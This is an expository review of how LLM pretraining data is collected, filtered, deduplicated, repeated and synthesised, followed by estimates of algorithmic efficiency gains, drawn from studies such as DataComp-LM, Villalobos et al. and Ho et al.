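Most training text comes from the web, and developers discard nearly all of what they download. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, measured what each step of this process contributes. Earlier comparisons of datasets had often varied the models and training methods too, which made it hard to tell what caused an improvement. Li and colleagues fixed the training recipe and changed only the data. Their models ranged from 412 million parameters trained on 8.2 billion tokens to 6.9 billion parameters trained on 276 billion. They ran 416 experiments and tested models on up to 53 tasks. Their main score, Core, averages 22 of them on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

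The first step is crawling, in which a program downloads a page, follows its links and repeats. Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion pages, is the basis of most open datasets. Li and colleagues took everything the archive had collected before 2023, a total of 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens.

Next, another program extracts the text. A web page is typically 10 to 20 times larger than its plain text because it also contains layout code and scripts. Some of the text is menus and advertisements. Common Crawl offers text it has already extracted, but models trained on it had a Core score of only 20.7. Two stricter extraction programs raised the score to 24.1 and 24.5. The team chose the one that scored 24.1 because it was eight times faster.

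Books and scientific papers are often PDF files, which need different treatment. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Alibaba gained trillions of tokens by using one model to read the pages as images and another to clean up the extracted text. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar system for Korean documents.

Simple rules then remove spam and pages in unwanted languages. Developers next remove duplicates, which waste computation and make the model more likely to memorise text. Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take far too long, so many developers use a method called MinHash. It cuts each document into short overlapping runs of words, turns each run into a number with a scrambling function, and keeps only the smallest number. If two documents share 90% of their combined runs, their smallest numbers have a 90% chance of matching. Repeating this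 with many different functions gives a good estimate of the overlap without comparing the texts. Li and colleagues also tried a method that checks whether the word runs in each new passage have already appeared. The results of the two methods were within 0.2 points of each other.

Choosing the best of the remaining pages made a bigger difference. The team compared several filters using models of 1.4 billion parameters:

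| Filter | Core score |
|---|---|
| Simple rules and removal of duplicates only | 27.5 |
| Keep the pages with the best link ranking | 26.1 |
| Remove pages with similar content | 27.1 |
| Ask a language model whether a page is useful | 28.6 |
| Keep text that a small language model predicts easily | 29.0 |
| Simple word-based classifier (fastText) | 30.2 |

The winning classifier uses only the words and pairs of words on a page. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages. The choice of good examples mattered greatly. A 6.9-billion-parameter model reached a Core score of 35.7 when the classifier's good examples were Wikipedia articles, and 41.0 when they were answers from an instruction-following dataset and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Keeping the top 10% of pages worked better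 than keeping 15% or 20%. Surprisingly, human judgements of quality were of little help in choosing pages.

Part of this gain may come from style, since many of the tests also consist of questions and answers. Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation, because the model's score rose from 51.8% to 52.7% when the team removed the passages that overlapped with the MMLU exam questions.

The filtered dataset contains 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the original pool. After training on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from this dataset, a model of about 7 billion parameters scored 63.7% on MMLU. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter version scored 66.2% with 6.6 times as much compute. The two models differ in more than their data, so the tests with a fixed recipe are better evidence that filtering works. In those tests, a model trained on the best earlier public dataset tested scored 36.9, about 4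 points below one trained on data from the new filter.

### Choosing the mix

Developers usually add books, encyclopedia articles and computer code to the web text. Li and colleagues found that replacing a third of the web text with these sources raised the scores of three weaker web collections by 1.4 to 2.2 points, but lowered the score of their own collection by 1.2 points. This result doesn't show that web text is enough, because their tests mostly measured language understanding. Their final model was weak at code and mathematics even though the team had added material on both.

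For Qwen3, Alibaba labelled over 30 trillion tokens by traits such as subject, educational value and safety, and chose the mix of training data by experimenting on small models. The data covers 119 languages and dialects, up from 29 in the previous generation. Alibaba trained Qwen3 first on about 30 trillion tokens of general text, then on 5 trillion with more science, code and reasoning, and finally on several hundred billion tokens of long documents.

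It is unclear how well small models can guide the choice of training data for larger ones. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting data and found that scores at 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.98 with scores at 2.8 billion and 0.84 with scores at 412 million. But in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence predicted that the best of three data mixes at 1.5 billion parameters would be the worst at 32 billion. Mathematics and instruction data help small models quickly, but the benefit levels off, while larger models keep gaining from web text. The prediction came from scaling laws fitted to smaller models, and the predicted gap between the best and worst mix at 32 billion was only about two points.

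The K2 Team also used a more lenient filter than Li and colleagues. The team rated 6.75 trillion tokens of web text with three classifiers and kept the highest of each document's three ratings, so a page could get into the top tier with a high rating from only one classifier. Even so, the top tier contained only 980 billion tokens and the next one 915 billion. To train on 15 trillion tokens from the top tier alone, a developer would have to use each token about 15 times.

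### When human text might run out

Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text there is. In a 2024 revision of their paper, they put the number of pages in Google's index at about 250 billion, the plain text on an average page at 7,000 bytes, and the length of a token at 4 bytes:

$$\frac{2.5\times10^{11}\times 7{,}000}{4}\approx 4.4\times10^{14}\ \text{tokens}$$

Their median estimate is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They assumed that developers could use 10% to 40% of this after filtering, and that training on it repeatedly could make it worth up to five times as much. Together, these adjustments leave an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

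The largest datasets at the time had about 10 trillion tokens. If they grew 2.4-fold a year, they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection based on compute and got a median date of 2028 for datasets reaching that size, with a range from 2026 to 2032. If developers kept training on more data than is compute-optimal, the date would come about a year earlier. Using the whole stock in one compute-optimal run would take about $5\times10^{28}$ FLOP, 100 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

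The size of the stock of text is very uncertain, but this changes the date it would run out by only about three years. The top of the range is 16 times the bottom, and demand growing 2.4-fold a year increases 16-fold in just over three years. New writing would delay the date only slightly, because Villalobos and colleagues expect the text on the indexed web to grow by at most 10% a year. The date depends more on what counts as usable text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. Later work showed that well-filtered web pages could be better training data than hand-picked collections, which made far more text usable.

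Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the stock of images is equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and the stock of video to 1,350 trillion. If these were as useful as text, they would roughly quadruple the total supply of data and delay its exhaustion by less than two years. Private messages and closed social networks might add another year and a half, but training on them would be a serious breach of privacy. Paying people to write is hardly practical, because ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

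### Using the same text again

Until 2023 most large language models were trained on their text only once. Muennighoff and colleagues trained over 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters, to measure the benefit of further passes, or epochs, over the same text. They trained the largest model for four epochs on 44 billion tokens and compared it with the same model trained once on 178 billion. The loss was only 0.5% higher with the repeated text.

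They summed up their results in a formula for the amount of new text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

$$D'=U+U R^{*}\left(1-e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

$U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of repetitions after the first epoch, and the fitted constant $R^{*}$ is about 15. With this value, four epochs are worth as much as 3.7 epochs of new text, and 16 epochs as much as 10.5. No amount of repetition can be worth more than 16 epochs of new text. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore consider text repeated for up to four epochs nearly as good as new text, and see useful gains up to about 16 epochs.

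Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, are less optimistic about heavy repetition. They agree that a token in the second epoch is worth almost as much as a new one (0.87 to 1.02 times, depending on the model and budget). But in their main experiments, with models of 23 to 361 million parameters, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five epochs when the training budget was at most 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten when it was 300. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, the average would fall to half only after about 25 epochs.

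The number of useful epochs also depends on the size of the model. Chai and Xiong found that the loss added by repetition, compared with training on new text, is roughly proportional to

$$z=\frac{(R_{\text{ep}}-1)\,N}{U}$$

where $R_{\text{ep}}$ is the number of epochs and $N$ is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model without adding any text therefore about doubles this penalty. With a fixed set of a billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. If the amount of text grows along with the model, the best number barely changes.

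Too much repetition can also do harm. In about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text, the loss was higher than after the single pass. The older formula cannot describe this, because the value it assigns to repeated tokens is never negative. Muennighoff and colleagues knew about this limitation and had seen the same problem in some of their own runs.

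Computer code can also supplement a limited supply of text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code could help as much as doubling the data, even on tests that involve only ordinary language.

### Text written by models

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for training another model. One common method is rephrasing, where a model rewrites an existing document in a different style. Rephrasing is partly an alternative to repeating the same documents, because training covers the same facts several times but in different words each time. Another common method is to have a model write new problems and solve them.

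Moonshot AI used this method for Kimi K2. The company's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), says the model was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot had a model rewrite factual texts piece by piece, in varied styles and perspectives, and then checked that the meaning hadn't changed. It also turned mathematical documents into study notes. *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025) notes that Moonshot rephrased factual texts at most twice for the final model.

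Before that, the company tested the method on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A Chinese-language guide to the report, *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), reproduces the results:

| Training text | Epochs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rephrased version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rephrased versions | 1 | 28.94% |

A single rephrased version, repeated ten times, brought 70% of the improvement. Most of the benefit in this test therefore seems to have come from the rewriting itself, perhaps because the new versions stated the facts more clearly. Less of it seems to have come from variety, the usual explanation, which is thought to prevent the model from memorising exact wording.

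Other developers have used much more synthetic data. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a training mix with over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text. About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's 22 trillion training tokens are synthetic. The K2 Team had models solve 250 million mathematical problems and write 259 million programming tasks.

The main difficulty was variety, since a model given the same request repeatedly writes much the same thing. The team therefore gave the model a random combination of a programming concept, a piece of real code and settings such as difficulty and subject area. Even then, 73% of the programming tasks ended with "Good luck!", which the team had to remove. The team left most of the solutions unchecked, reasoning that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of correct steps and that discarding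 all such solutions would reduce variety.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a Meta study that trained over 1,000 models, provides the best controlled evidence. With large amounts of data, training on a mix of one third rephrased text and two thirds natural web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than training on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on web text, and training only on textbook-style synthetic text led to notably higher loss in many subject areas. The best share of rephrased text was usually around 30%. K2-Horizon used a higher share of synthetic text, about 45%, but much of it was worked solutions to problems, which are scarce on the web.

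Synthetic data can also make models worse. A model's output contains fewer rare phrases and facts than the text it learned from. If each new model trains on the previous model's output, more is lost each time, and the text becomes more uniform and less realistic. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies that found such effects, and others in which keeping human text in the mix reduced them. They considered synthetic data most promising in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the answers.

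### What had happened by 2026

If the largest published dataset had kept growing by 2.4 times a year after Qwen3, it would have reached about 145 trillion tokens by November 2026. The models with published figures stayed far below that:

| Model | Released | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion |
| Arcee Trinity Large | early 2026 | 17 trillion |
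| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 8.2 trillion |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 trillion |
| K2-Horizon, four of six models | November 2026 | 22 trillion |

These figures don't show that text has run out. Qwen3's total, which includes trillions of synthetic tokens, is about a tenth of the effective stock that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. Most developers in the table also have much less compute than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which do not publish the size of their datasets. The published models do show a shortage of high-quality text, and developers have responded by rephrasing it and generating more.

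Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that limits on the amount and quality of data were already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. It says that progress in 2025 would have been faster with more good internet text, but that new techniques, such as reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, kept up the overall pace. The claim about faster progress is an informed judgement, because the text needed to test it doesn't exist.

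## Algorithmic efficiency: its definition and estimates from past models

Better network designs, training methods and text selection let a developer reach the same result with less training compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures that saving. If an old method needs $10^{22}$ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs $10^{21}$, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. The compute-equivalent gain of an innovation is the factor by which a developer without it would have to increase training compute to get the same benefit. An innovation that halves the compute needed for a given loss has a compute-equivalent gain of 2.

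Turning a lower loss into a compute-equivalent gain requires knowing how quickly loss falls as compute grows. Suppose an old method has a loss of 3.00 at $10^{21}$ FLOP, and every tenfold increase in compute lowers its loss by 5%. A new method that reaches 2.85 at $10^{21}$ FLOP has matched the old one at $10^{22}$, so its gain is 10. If every tenfold increase lowered the loss by 20%, the old method would need only 1.7 times the compute to reach 2.85, so the gain would be 1.7. The same improvement in loss therefore equals a larger compute gain when loss falls slowly, and much of the disagreement about algorithmic progress is about how quickly loss falls with compute.

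### What does not count

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives two reasons why training a model to a given level gets cheaper. A dollar buys more computation, and training needs less computation. Algorithmic efficiency refers only to the second. Cost can fall much more than the computation needed, as Hernandez and Brown (2020) show in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* for one level of accuracy on ImageNet. The FLOP needed to reach it fell tenfold in about four years. In a public contest that started in 2017, the cost of reaching it fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. The cost also reflects cheaper chips, cheaper cloud services and better utilisation.

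Estimates of algorithmic efficiency in language models usually leave out post-training, the later stages that teach a pretrained model to follow instructions or to reason. Post-training can raise test scores a lot without changing the compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss.

### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Hernandez and Brown, both then at OpenAI, asked how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet. They trained public versions of well-known image networks until each one's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of ImageNet photographs, the score of their own copy of AlexNet. They calculated the compute each network had used by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images processed to reach that score.

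| Network | Saving from fewer passes through the images | Saving from less arithmetic per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| GoogLeNet | 11x | 0.38x | 4.3x |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2x | 1.35x | 11x |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8x | 5.5x | 21x |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5x | 5.5x | 25x |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22x | 2.0x | 44x |

GoogLeNet did more than twice as much arithmetic per pass as AlexNet but needed only an eleventh of the passes. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law, the trend of transistor counts per chip doubling about every two years, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same seven years.

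The figure of 44 depends on some details of the method. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, the figure would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also lowered the learning rate smoothly for the newer networks but in steps for AlexNet. The smooth schedule often made the newer networks look two to four times as efficient, and AlexNet might have benefited from it too.

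Even so, Hernandez and Brown think that 44 probably understates progress in image recognition. Their measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out the compute that AlexNet saved compared with earlier methods, which might have needed an enormous amount to match its performance. Progress was faster in translation than in image recognition. They calculate that the transformer of 2017 matched an LSTM system from 2014 with 61 times less compute, so the compute needed halved every six months.

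### Fitting a formula to many image networks

The result also depends on the chosen level of accuracy. An easy target makes algorithmic progress look small, because old methods can reach it with a little more compute. Old methods may need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, so progress there looks much larger. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimate that the compute required would halve every 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60% on the first guess, but in less than a month for 88%.

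They therefore took data on over a hundred ImageNet models and fitted a single formula that predicts accuracy from compute, the number of training images and the year of publication. If newer models do better than older ones with the same compute and data, the difference counts as algorithmic progress. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% range of 4 to 25 months. Almost all of the measured progress was in using compute more efficiently, and any progress in using images more efficiently was too small to distinguish from zero.

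Erdil and Besiroglu also divided the credit for higher accuracy among compute, data and algorithms. This is hard because the benefit of one often depends on the others. Suppose an old network scores 60%, and would score 70% with more compute, 68% with better methods and 84% with both. If compute comes first, it adds 10 points and better methods add 14. If better methods come first, they add 8 and compute adds 16. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each one's contribution over the possible orders, so compute gets 13 of the 24 points and methods get 11.

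By this rule, algorithms account for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, a residual network, and compute accounts for the other 29%. From ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later and much larger model, algorithms account for only 25% of the improvement, compute for 50%, and additional images for the remaining 25%. Over the longest span, from AlexNet to a 2022 transformer called ViT-e, algorithms and compute contributed about equally, at 42% and 44%.

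### Estimating the trend for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the same approach to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected results for over 400 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard test sets, two from Wikipedia and one, the Penn Treebank, mostly from news. About 230 of the models had all the necessary details, which were perplexity, date, parameter count and amount of training data. The main fit used at most three models per paper, which excluded about 50 more.

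The formula is the Chinchilla scaling law with two changes. It has no floor, because the data were too noisy to estimate one, and both penalties are smaller for models published later:

$$L=\frac{A}{\left(N e^{g_N t}\right)^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{\left(D e^{g_D t}\right)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of years from a reference date to the model's publication. A later model behaves as if it had more parameters and more training data than it really has, and these "effective" amounts grow at yearly rates of $g_N$ and $g_D$. The size penalty then shrinks at a yearly rate of $\alpha_{\text{year}}=\alpha g_N$, and the data penalty at $\beta_{\text{year}}=\beta g_D$. The team estimated these two rates and the exponents, so the growth rate of effective data is $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, and that of effective parameters is $\alpha_{\text{year}}/\alpha$. The published coefficients are $\beta_{\text{year}}=0.038$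 and $\beta=0.030$ for data, and $\alpha_{\text{year}}=-0.001$ and $\alpha=0.083$ for parameters. Since training compute is about $6ND$, the two growth rates add up:

$$\frac{0.038}{0.030}+\frac{-0.001}{0.083}\approx1.27-0.01=1.26\ \text{per year},\qquad \frac{\ln 2}{1.26}\approx0.55\ \text{years}$$

By this calculation, algorithmic progress doubles the value of a given amount of compute every 6.6 months. Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to many random resamples of the data and report a median of 6.1 months, with a 90% range of 3.3 to 11.3 months.

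The better-known figure of eight months comes from pooling the estimates of many formulas. The team tested about 90 variants by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. The pooled median is 7.5 months. The abstract of the published paper gives about 8 months, with a 90% range of 2 to 22 months. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8 months, efficiency grows 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 64 times. Ho and colleagues doubt the fast end. Epoch AI's summary of the study gives a narrower range of 5 to 14 months, which comes from the preprint.

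The fit could hardly separate progress in using data from progress in using parameters, so its split between the two is unreliable. The coefficients seem to attribute all the progress to better use of data and none to better use of parameters, but when the team resampled its dataset, a higher $\beta_{\text{year}}$ usually came with a lower $\alpha_{\text{year}}$. Their combined effect was more certain and was positive in about 95% of the resamples.

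Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, the pooled trend compounds to a gain of about 22,000 times, which is larger than any gain observed. Ho and colleagues found no pair of models in their data that differed even 10,000-fold in compute at the same performance, partly because hardly anyone trained very large models with the early methods. They also compared the compute of actual models with similar perplexities. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a large Nvidia language model from 2019, halved every 11.7 months. For a second reference model, it halved every 16.6 months. These rates amount to gains of 1.6 to 2 times a year, clearly slower than the main estimate. The same kind of comparison in the preprint, with three reference models, gave halving times of 5.9, 6.9 and 14.9 months, so this method is also sensitive to the choice of reference model.

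### How much credit algorithms get

Ho and colleagues compared pairs of models and used Shapley values to divide up the reduction in perplexity from one model to the other. They attribute 60% to 95% of it to larger models and more data, and 5% to 40% to better algorithms. The table shows some of the pairs. An RNN, or recurrent neural network, is a simpler relative of the LSTM.

| Earlier and later model | Larger model | More data | Better algorithms |
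|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 16.9% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 | 50.2% | 26.0% | 24.4% |
| LSTM (2016) to Gopher | 68.8% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 | 56.8% | 38.2% | 5.0% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher | 61.9% | 25.4% | 12.9% |

The first pair lies slightly outside the 5% to 40% range that the team carried over from the preprint. Ho and colleagues call the shares illustrative because they rest on single best-fit values of quite uncertain coefficients.

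The share attributed to algorithms depends on how much everything else grew, and developers increased compute very quickly after 2018, so the lower shares for later models do not mean that algorithmic progress slowed. When the team let the rate of progress change in a given year, the estimated rate was usually slightly higher afterwards. The difference was large only when the change was placed at the start of 2017, and the data were too sparse to determine whether progress had sped up.

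Ho and colleagues also used the formula to estimate what the transformer contributed. They added a term that lowers the loss of every transformer by the same percentage, and the best fit was 5.4%. Because loss falls slowly with compute in their formula, this small reduction corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6, with a 90% range of 4.3 to 34.5. On a logarithmic scale, that is 23% of the 22,000-fold total, or about two years of progress. The paper's conclusion gives a range of 3 to 46, but that range goes with the preprint's estimate of 7.2.

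The 61-fold saving in translation is larger, but it comes from comparing two systems three years apart, so it includes other improvements from those years. Ho and colleagues compared transformers with all other designs in their data, on tests where the transformer's ability to draw on distant tokens may not improve its score.

### Problems with the language estimate

The range is wide partly because the data include few models from before 2017. Newer models also tend to have both better methods and more compute, which makes it hard to estimate statistically how much each lowered the loss.

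The formula also counts better text as better algorithms, because it includes the amount of training data but not its quality. In a reimplementation of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of fixed size lowered perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 8.27 to 5.59. The preprint equates a year of algorithmic progress with a reduction in perplexity of around 10%, so this one change in the data would look like nearly four years of progress. Ho and colleagues expect this problem to affect only a few of their models. Better filtering saves compute, so it arguably should count as algorithmic progress, but then the estimate cannot separate the contribution of data from that of algorithms.

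Another problem is that one scaling law has to describe every model design. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their scaling law to dense transformers, while more than half of the models in this dataset are LSTMs and other older networks. Ho and colleagues tried letting the exponents change over time, which fitted the data about as well. However, their main formula assumes that an innovation multiplies effective data or parameters by the same factor at every size, although some innovations help only large models and others stop helping as models grow. The team therefore warns against concluding that modern methods could make a tiny model as good as a huge old one.

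Whitfill (2025) raises a further objection in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Developers choose how much data and compute to use knowing how good their methods are, but the formula does not account for differences in methods between developers in the same year. A developer with excellent methods may need less data to release a leading model. More data would then go with worse methods, and the fit would underestimate the benefit of data and attribute too much of the progress to the passing of time. The bias could also go the other way, since the developers with the most data may also have the best methods.

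Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and years from the study. The true rate of progress was set at 45% a year, but the estimated rate was 93% when data and the quality of methods had a correlation of −0.5, and 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5. These estimates depend on how much the simulated methods vary, which Whitfill had to assume.

There is some evidence that the real bias exaggerates progress. Experiments that change the amount of data while keeping the methods fixed put $\beta$ at about 0.37, as in the refitted Chinchilla formula, while the preprint's value is 0.04. Since the growth rate of effective data is $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, Whitfill calculates that the preprint's rate may be about nine times too high. With the preprint's $\beta_{\text{year}}$ of 0.036, the rate would fall from 0.90 a year to about 0.10, and effective data would take seven years to double.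 Because the rate compounds, the gain from better use of data over nine years would shrink from about 3,300-fold to 2.4-fold.

Such slow progress is hard to reconcile with the comparisons of actual models, which do not depend on $\beta$ and in which the compute needed halved every 12 to 17 months. The two values of $\beta$ are also not quite comparable, because the Chinchilla exponent describes loss above a floor and the main formula here has no floor. Ho and colleagues say that adding one hardly changed their exponents, however. They suspect that the gap instead comes from the range of compute in their data, where different scaling laws have similar slopes. Whitfill calls the ninefold estimate a first pass. It is better evidence that the eight-month figure is fragile than that the true rate is close to zero.

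### Estimates from prices

Another way to estimate progress is to track the price of a given level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines the prices that companies charged per token between April 2024 and November 2025 with the number of tokens that models used on three tests: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (faults to fix in real software). It counts tokens because newer models often write much longer answers, so a model with a lower price per token can still cost more to use.

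The price of reaching a fixed score fell 5.3-fold a year for GPQA-Diamond, 11.7-fold for AIME and 4.7-fold for SWE-bench Verified. The last figure comes from only 13 data points, and its 90% range includes the possibility of no fall. To separate the effect of algorithms from that of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so no single company can charge much more than the hardware costs. Their prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. Correcting for yearly hardware improvement left about 3.2 and 3.3, which is the basis for the paper's estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises about threefold a year. The correction is slightly too large because the paper treats a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar as a 30% fall in cost. The correct factor would give about 3.5 and 3.6.

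The choice of models matters more. These figures cover only models that offered a better score or a lower price than any earlier model. When all open-weight models are included, the hardware-adjusted gain falls to 1.9-fold a year on AIME and disappears on GPQA-Diamond. Gundlach and colleagues point out that developers also design models for speed or for other tasks, so a high price for a given score on one test doesn't necessarily mean that a model's methods are poor.

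*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, compares the threefold gain with two other estimates. The halving times are eight months for the language study, six months for a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and seven and a half months for the price study. The agreement is weaker support than it seems because the price study measures the cost of running models, not training them. If developers train smaller models on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, the price can fall while training efficiency stays the same. Test scores also benefit from post-training, which the language study leaves out.

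| Estimate | Held constant | Period | Halving time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7x |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet accuracy | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 2.5x |
| Ho and colleagues, preferred formula | Perplexity | 2012–2023 | 6.1 months | 3.9x |
| Ho and colleagues, all formulas | Perplexity | 2012–2023 | about 8 months | 2.8x |
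| Ho and colleagues, actual models compared | Perplexity | 2019–2023 | 12–17 months | 1.6–2x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Test score, cost of running open models | 2024–2025 | 7.6 months | 3x |

Small differences in the yearly efficiency gain compound quickly. Over ten years, a gain of 1.7 times a year comes to about 200-fold, and one of 2.8 times to about 30,000-fold. Tadepalli (2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*) needed a rate of efficiency progress to model how AI might speed up AI research, and found that estimates differ by a factor of ten, more than for any other input. Whitfill recommends controlled experiments, in which researchers set the compute themselves and change only the method, so that a developer's choices cannot bias the result.

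## Experiments on which innovations saved compute, and at what scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used controlled experiments of the kind Whitfill recommends to find out what had produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models. The experiments on small models explained only a small part of it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues attribute most of the rest to two changes that save more compute as training runs get larger.

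### Reverting one component at a time

An ablation experiment removes or reverts one component to measure what it contributed. Gundlach and colleagues took a transformer of 3.6 million parameters with modern components, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That loss is poor, equivalent to a perplexity of about 200, but it was the lowest that every version reached.

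| Modern component and what it replaced | Gain from this change alone |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each attention or feed-forward part instead of after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW instead of gradient descent with momentum | 1.67x |
| Rotary position encoding instead of the 2017 version | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU neurons instead of GELU | 1.17x |
| A simpler form of normalisation (RMSNorm) | 1.09x |
| A different learning-rate schedule | under 1.05x |

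The gains were even smaller in combination. Excluding the change from gradient descent to AdamW, the gains in the table multiply to about 3.55, but when Gundlach and colleagues reverted all of these components at once, the difference was only a factor of 1.33. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the older design that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted factor of 21.7, but they measured 7.9. They explain that the parts of a modern model suit one another, so putting a single old part into a modern model does more damage than that part did in the old model.

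Some of the shortfall comes from the measurement method. The 1.33 and 7.9 figures are based on lines fitted to models of many sizes. Individual training runs gave 2.7 for the transformer components, much closer to 3.55, and 5.9 for the whole change from the LSTM.

Three other improvements were hard to test at this size, so the team took estimates from the literature: a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, at most 3 for better training text, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives a small-scale total of about 76, and the historical estimate is 290 times that.

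### Why the gain over the LSTM grows with compute

All of these figures describe very small models. To see whether the gains change with size, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. They used two versions of the transformer, a modern one and one with the older components, which resembles the designs of 2017. After they subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the loss $L$, it followed a power law in training compute $C$ for each design:

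$$\begin{aligned}\text{LSTM:}\quad & L-1.9=39.7\,C^{-0.067}\\ \text{2017-style transformer:}\quad & L-1.9=74.9\,C^{-0.089}\\ \text{Modern transformer:}\quad & L-1.9=86.2\,C^{-0.093}\end{aligned}$$

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the newer components save roughly the same factor of compute at every size. The LSTM has a clearly smaller exponent, so its loss falls more slowly as compute grows. Moving from LSTMs to transformers is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain varies with training compute.

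The equations show by how much. Suppose a 2017-style transformer trains with $C$ FLOP and an LSTM needs $C'$ FLOP to reach the same loss. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio gives

$$\frac{C'}{C}=\left(\frac{39.7}{74.9}\right)^{1/0.067}C^{\,0.089/0.067-1}\approx 7.7\times10^{-5}\,C^{0.33}$$

Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.1. If the two exponents were equal, the exponent of $C$ would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale.

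| Transformer's compute | Loss above the floor | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ FLOP | 2.82 | $1.4\times10^{17}$ FLOP | 14x |
| $10^{18}$ FLOP | 1.87 | $6.2\times10^{19}$ FLOP | 62x |
| $10^{20}$ FLOP | 1.24 | $2.8\times10^{22}$ FLOP | 280x |
| $10^{22}$ FLOP | 0.83 | $1.3\times10^{25}$ FLOP | 1,300x |

The size of the gain also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. An LSTM needs 1,300 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with $10^{22}$ FLOP. If the LSTM is instead the one trained with $10^{22}$ FLOP, a transformer could match it with about 220 times less compute.

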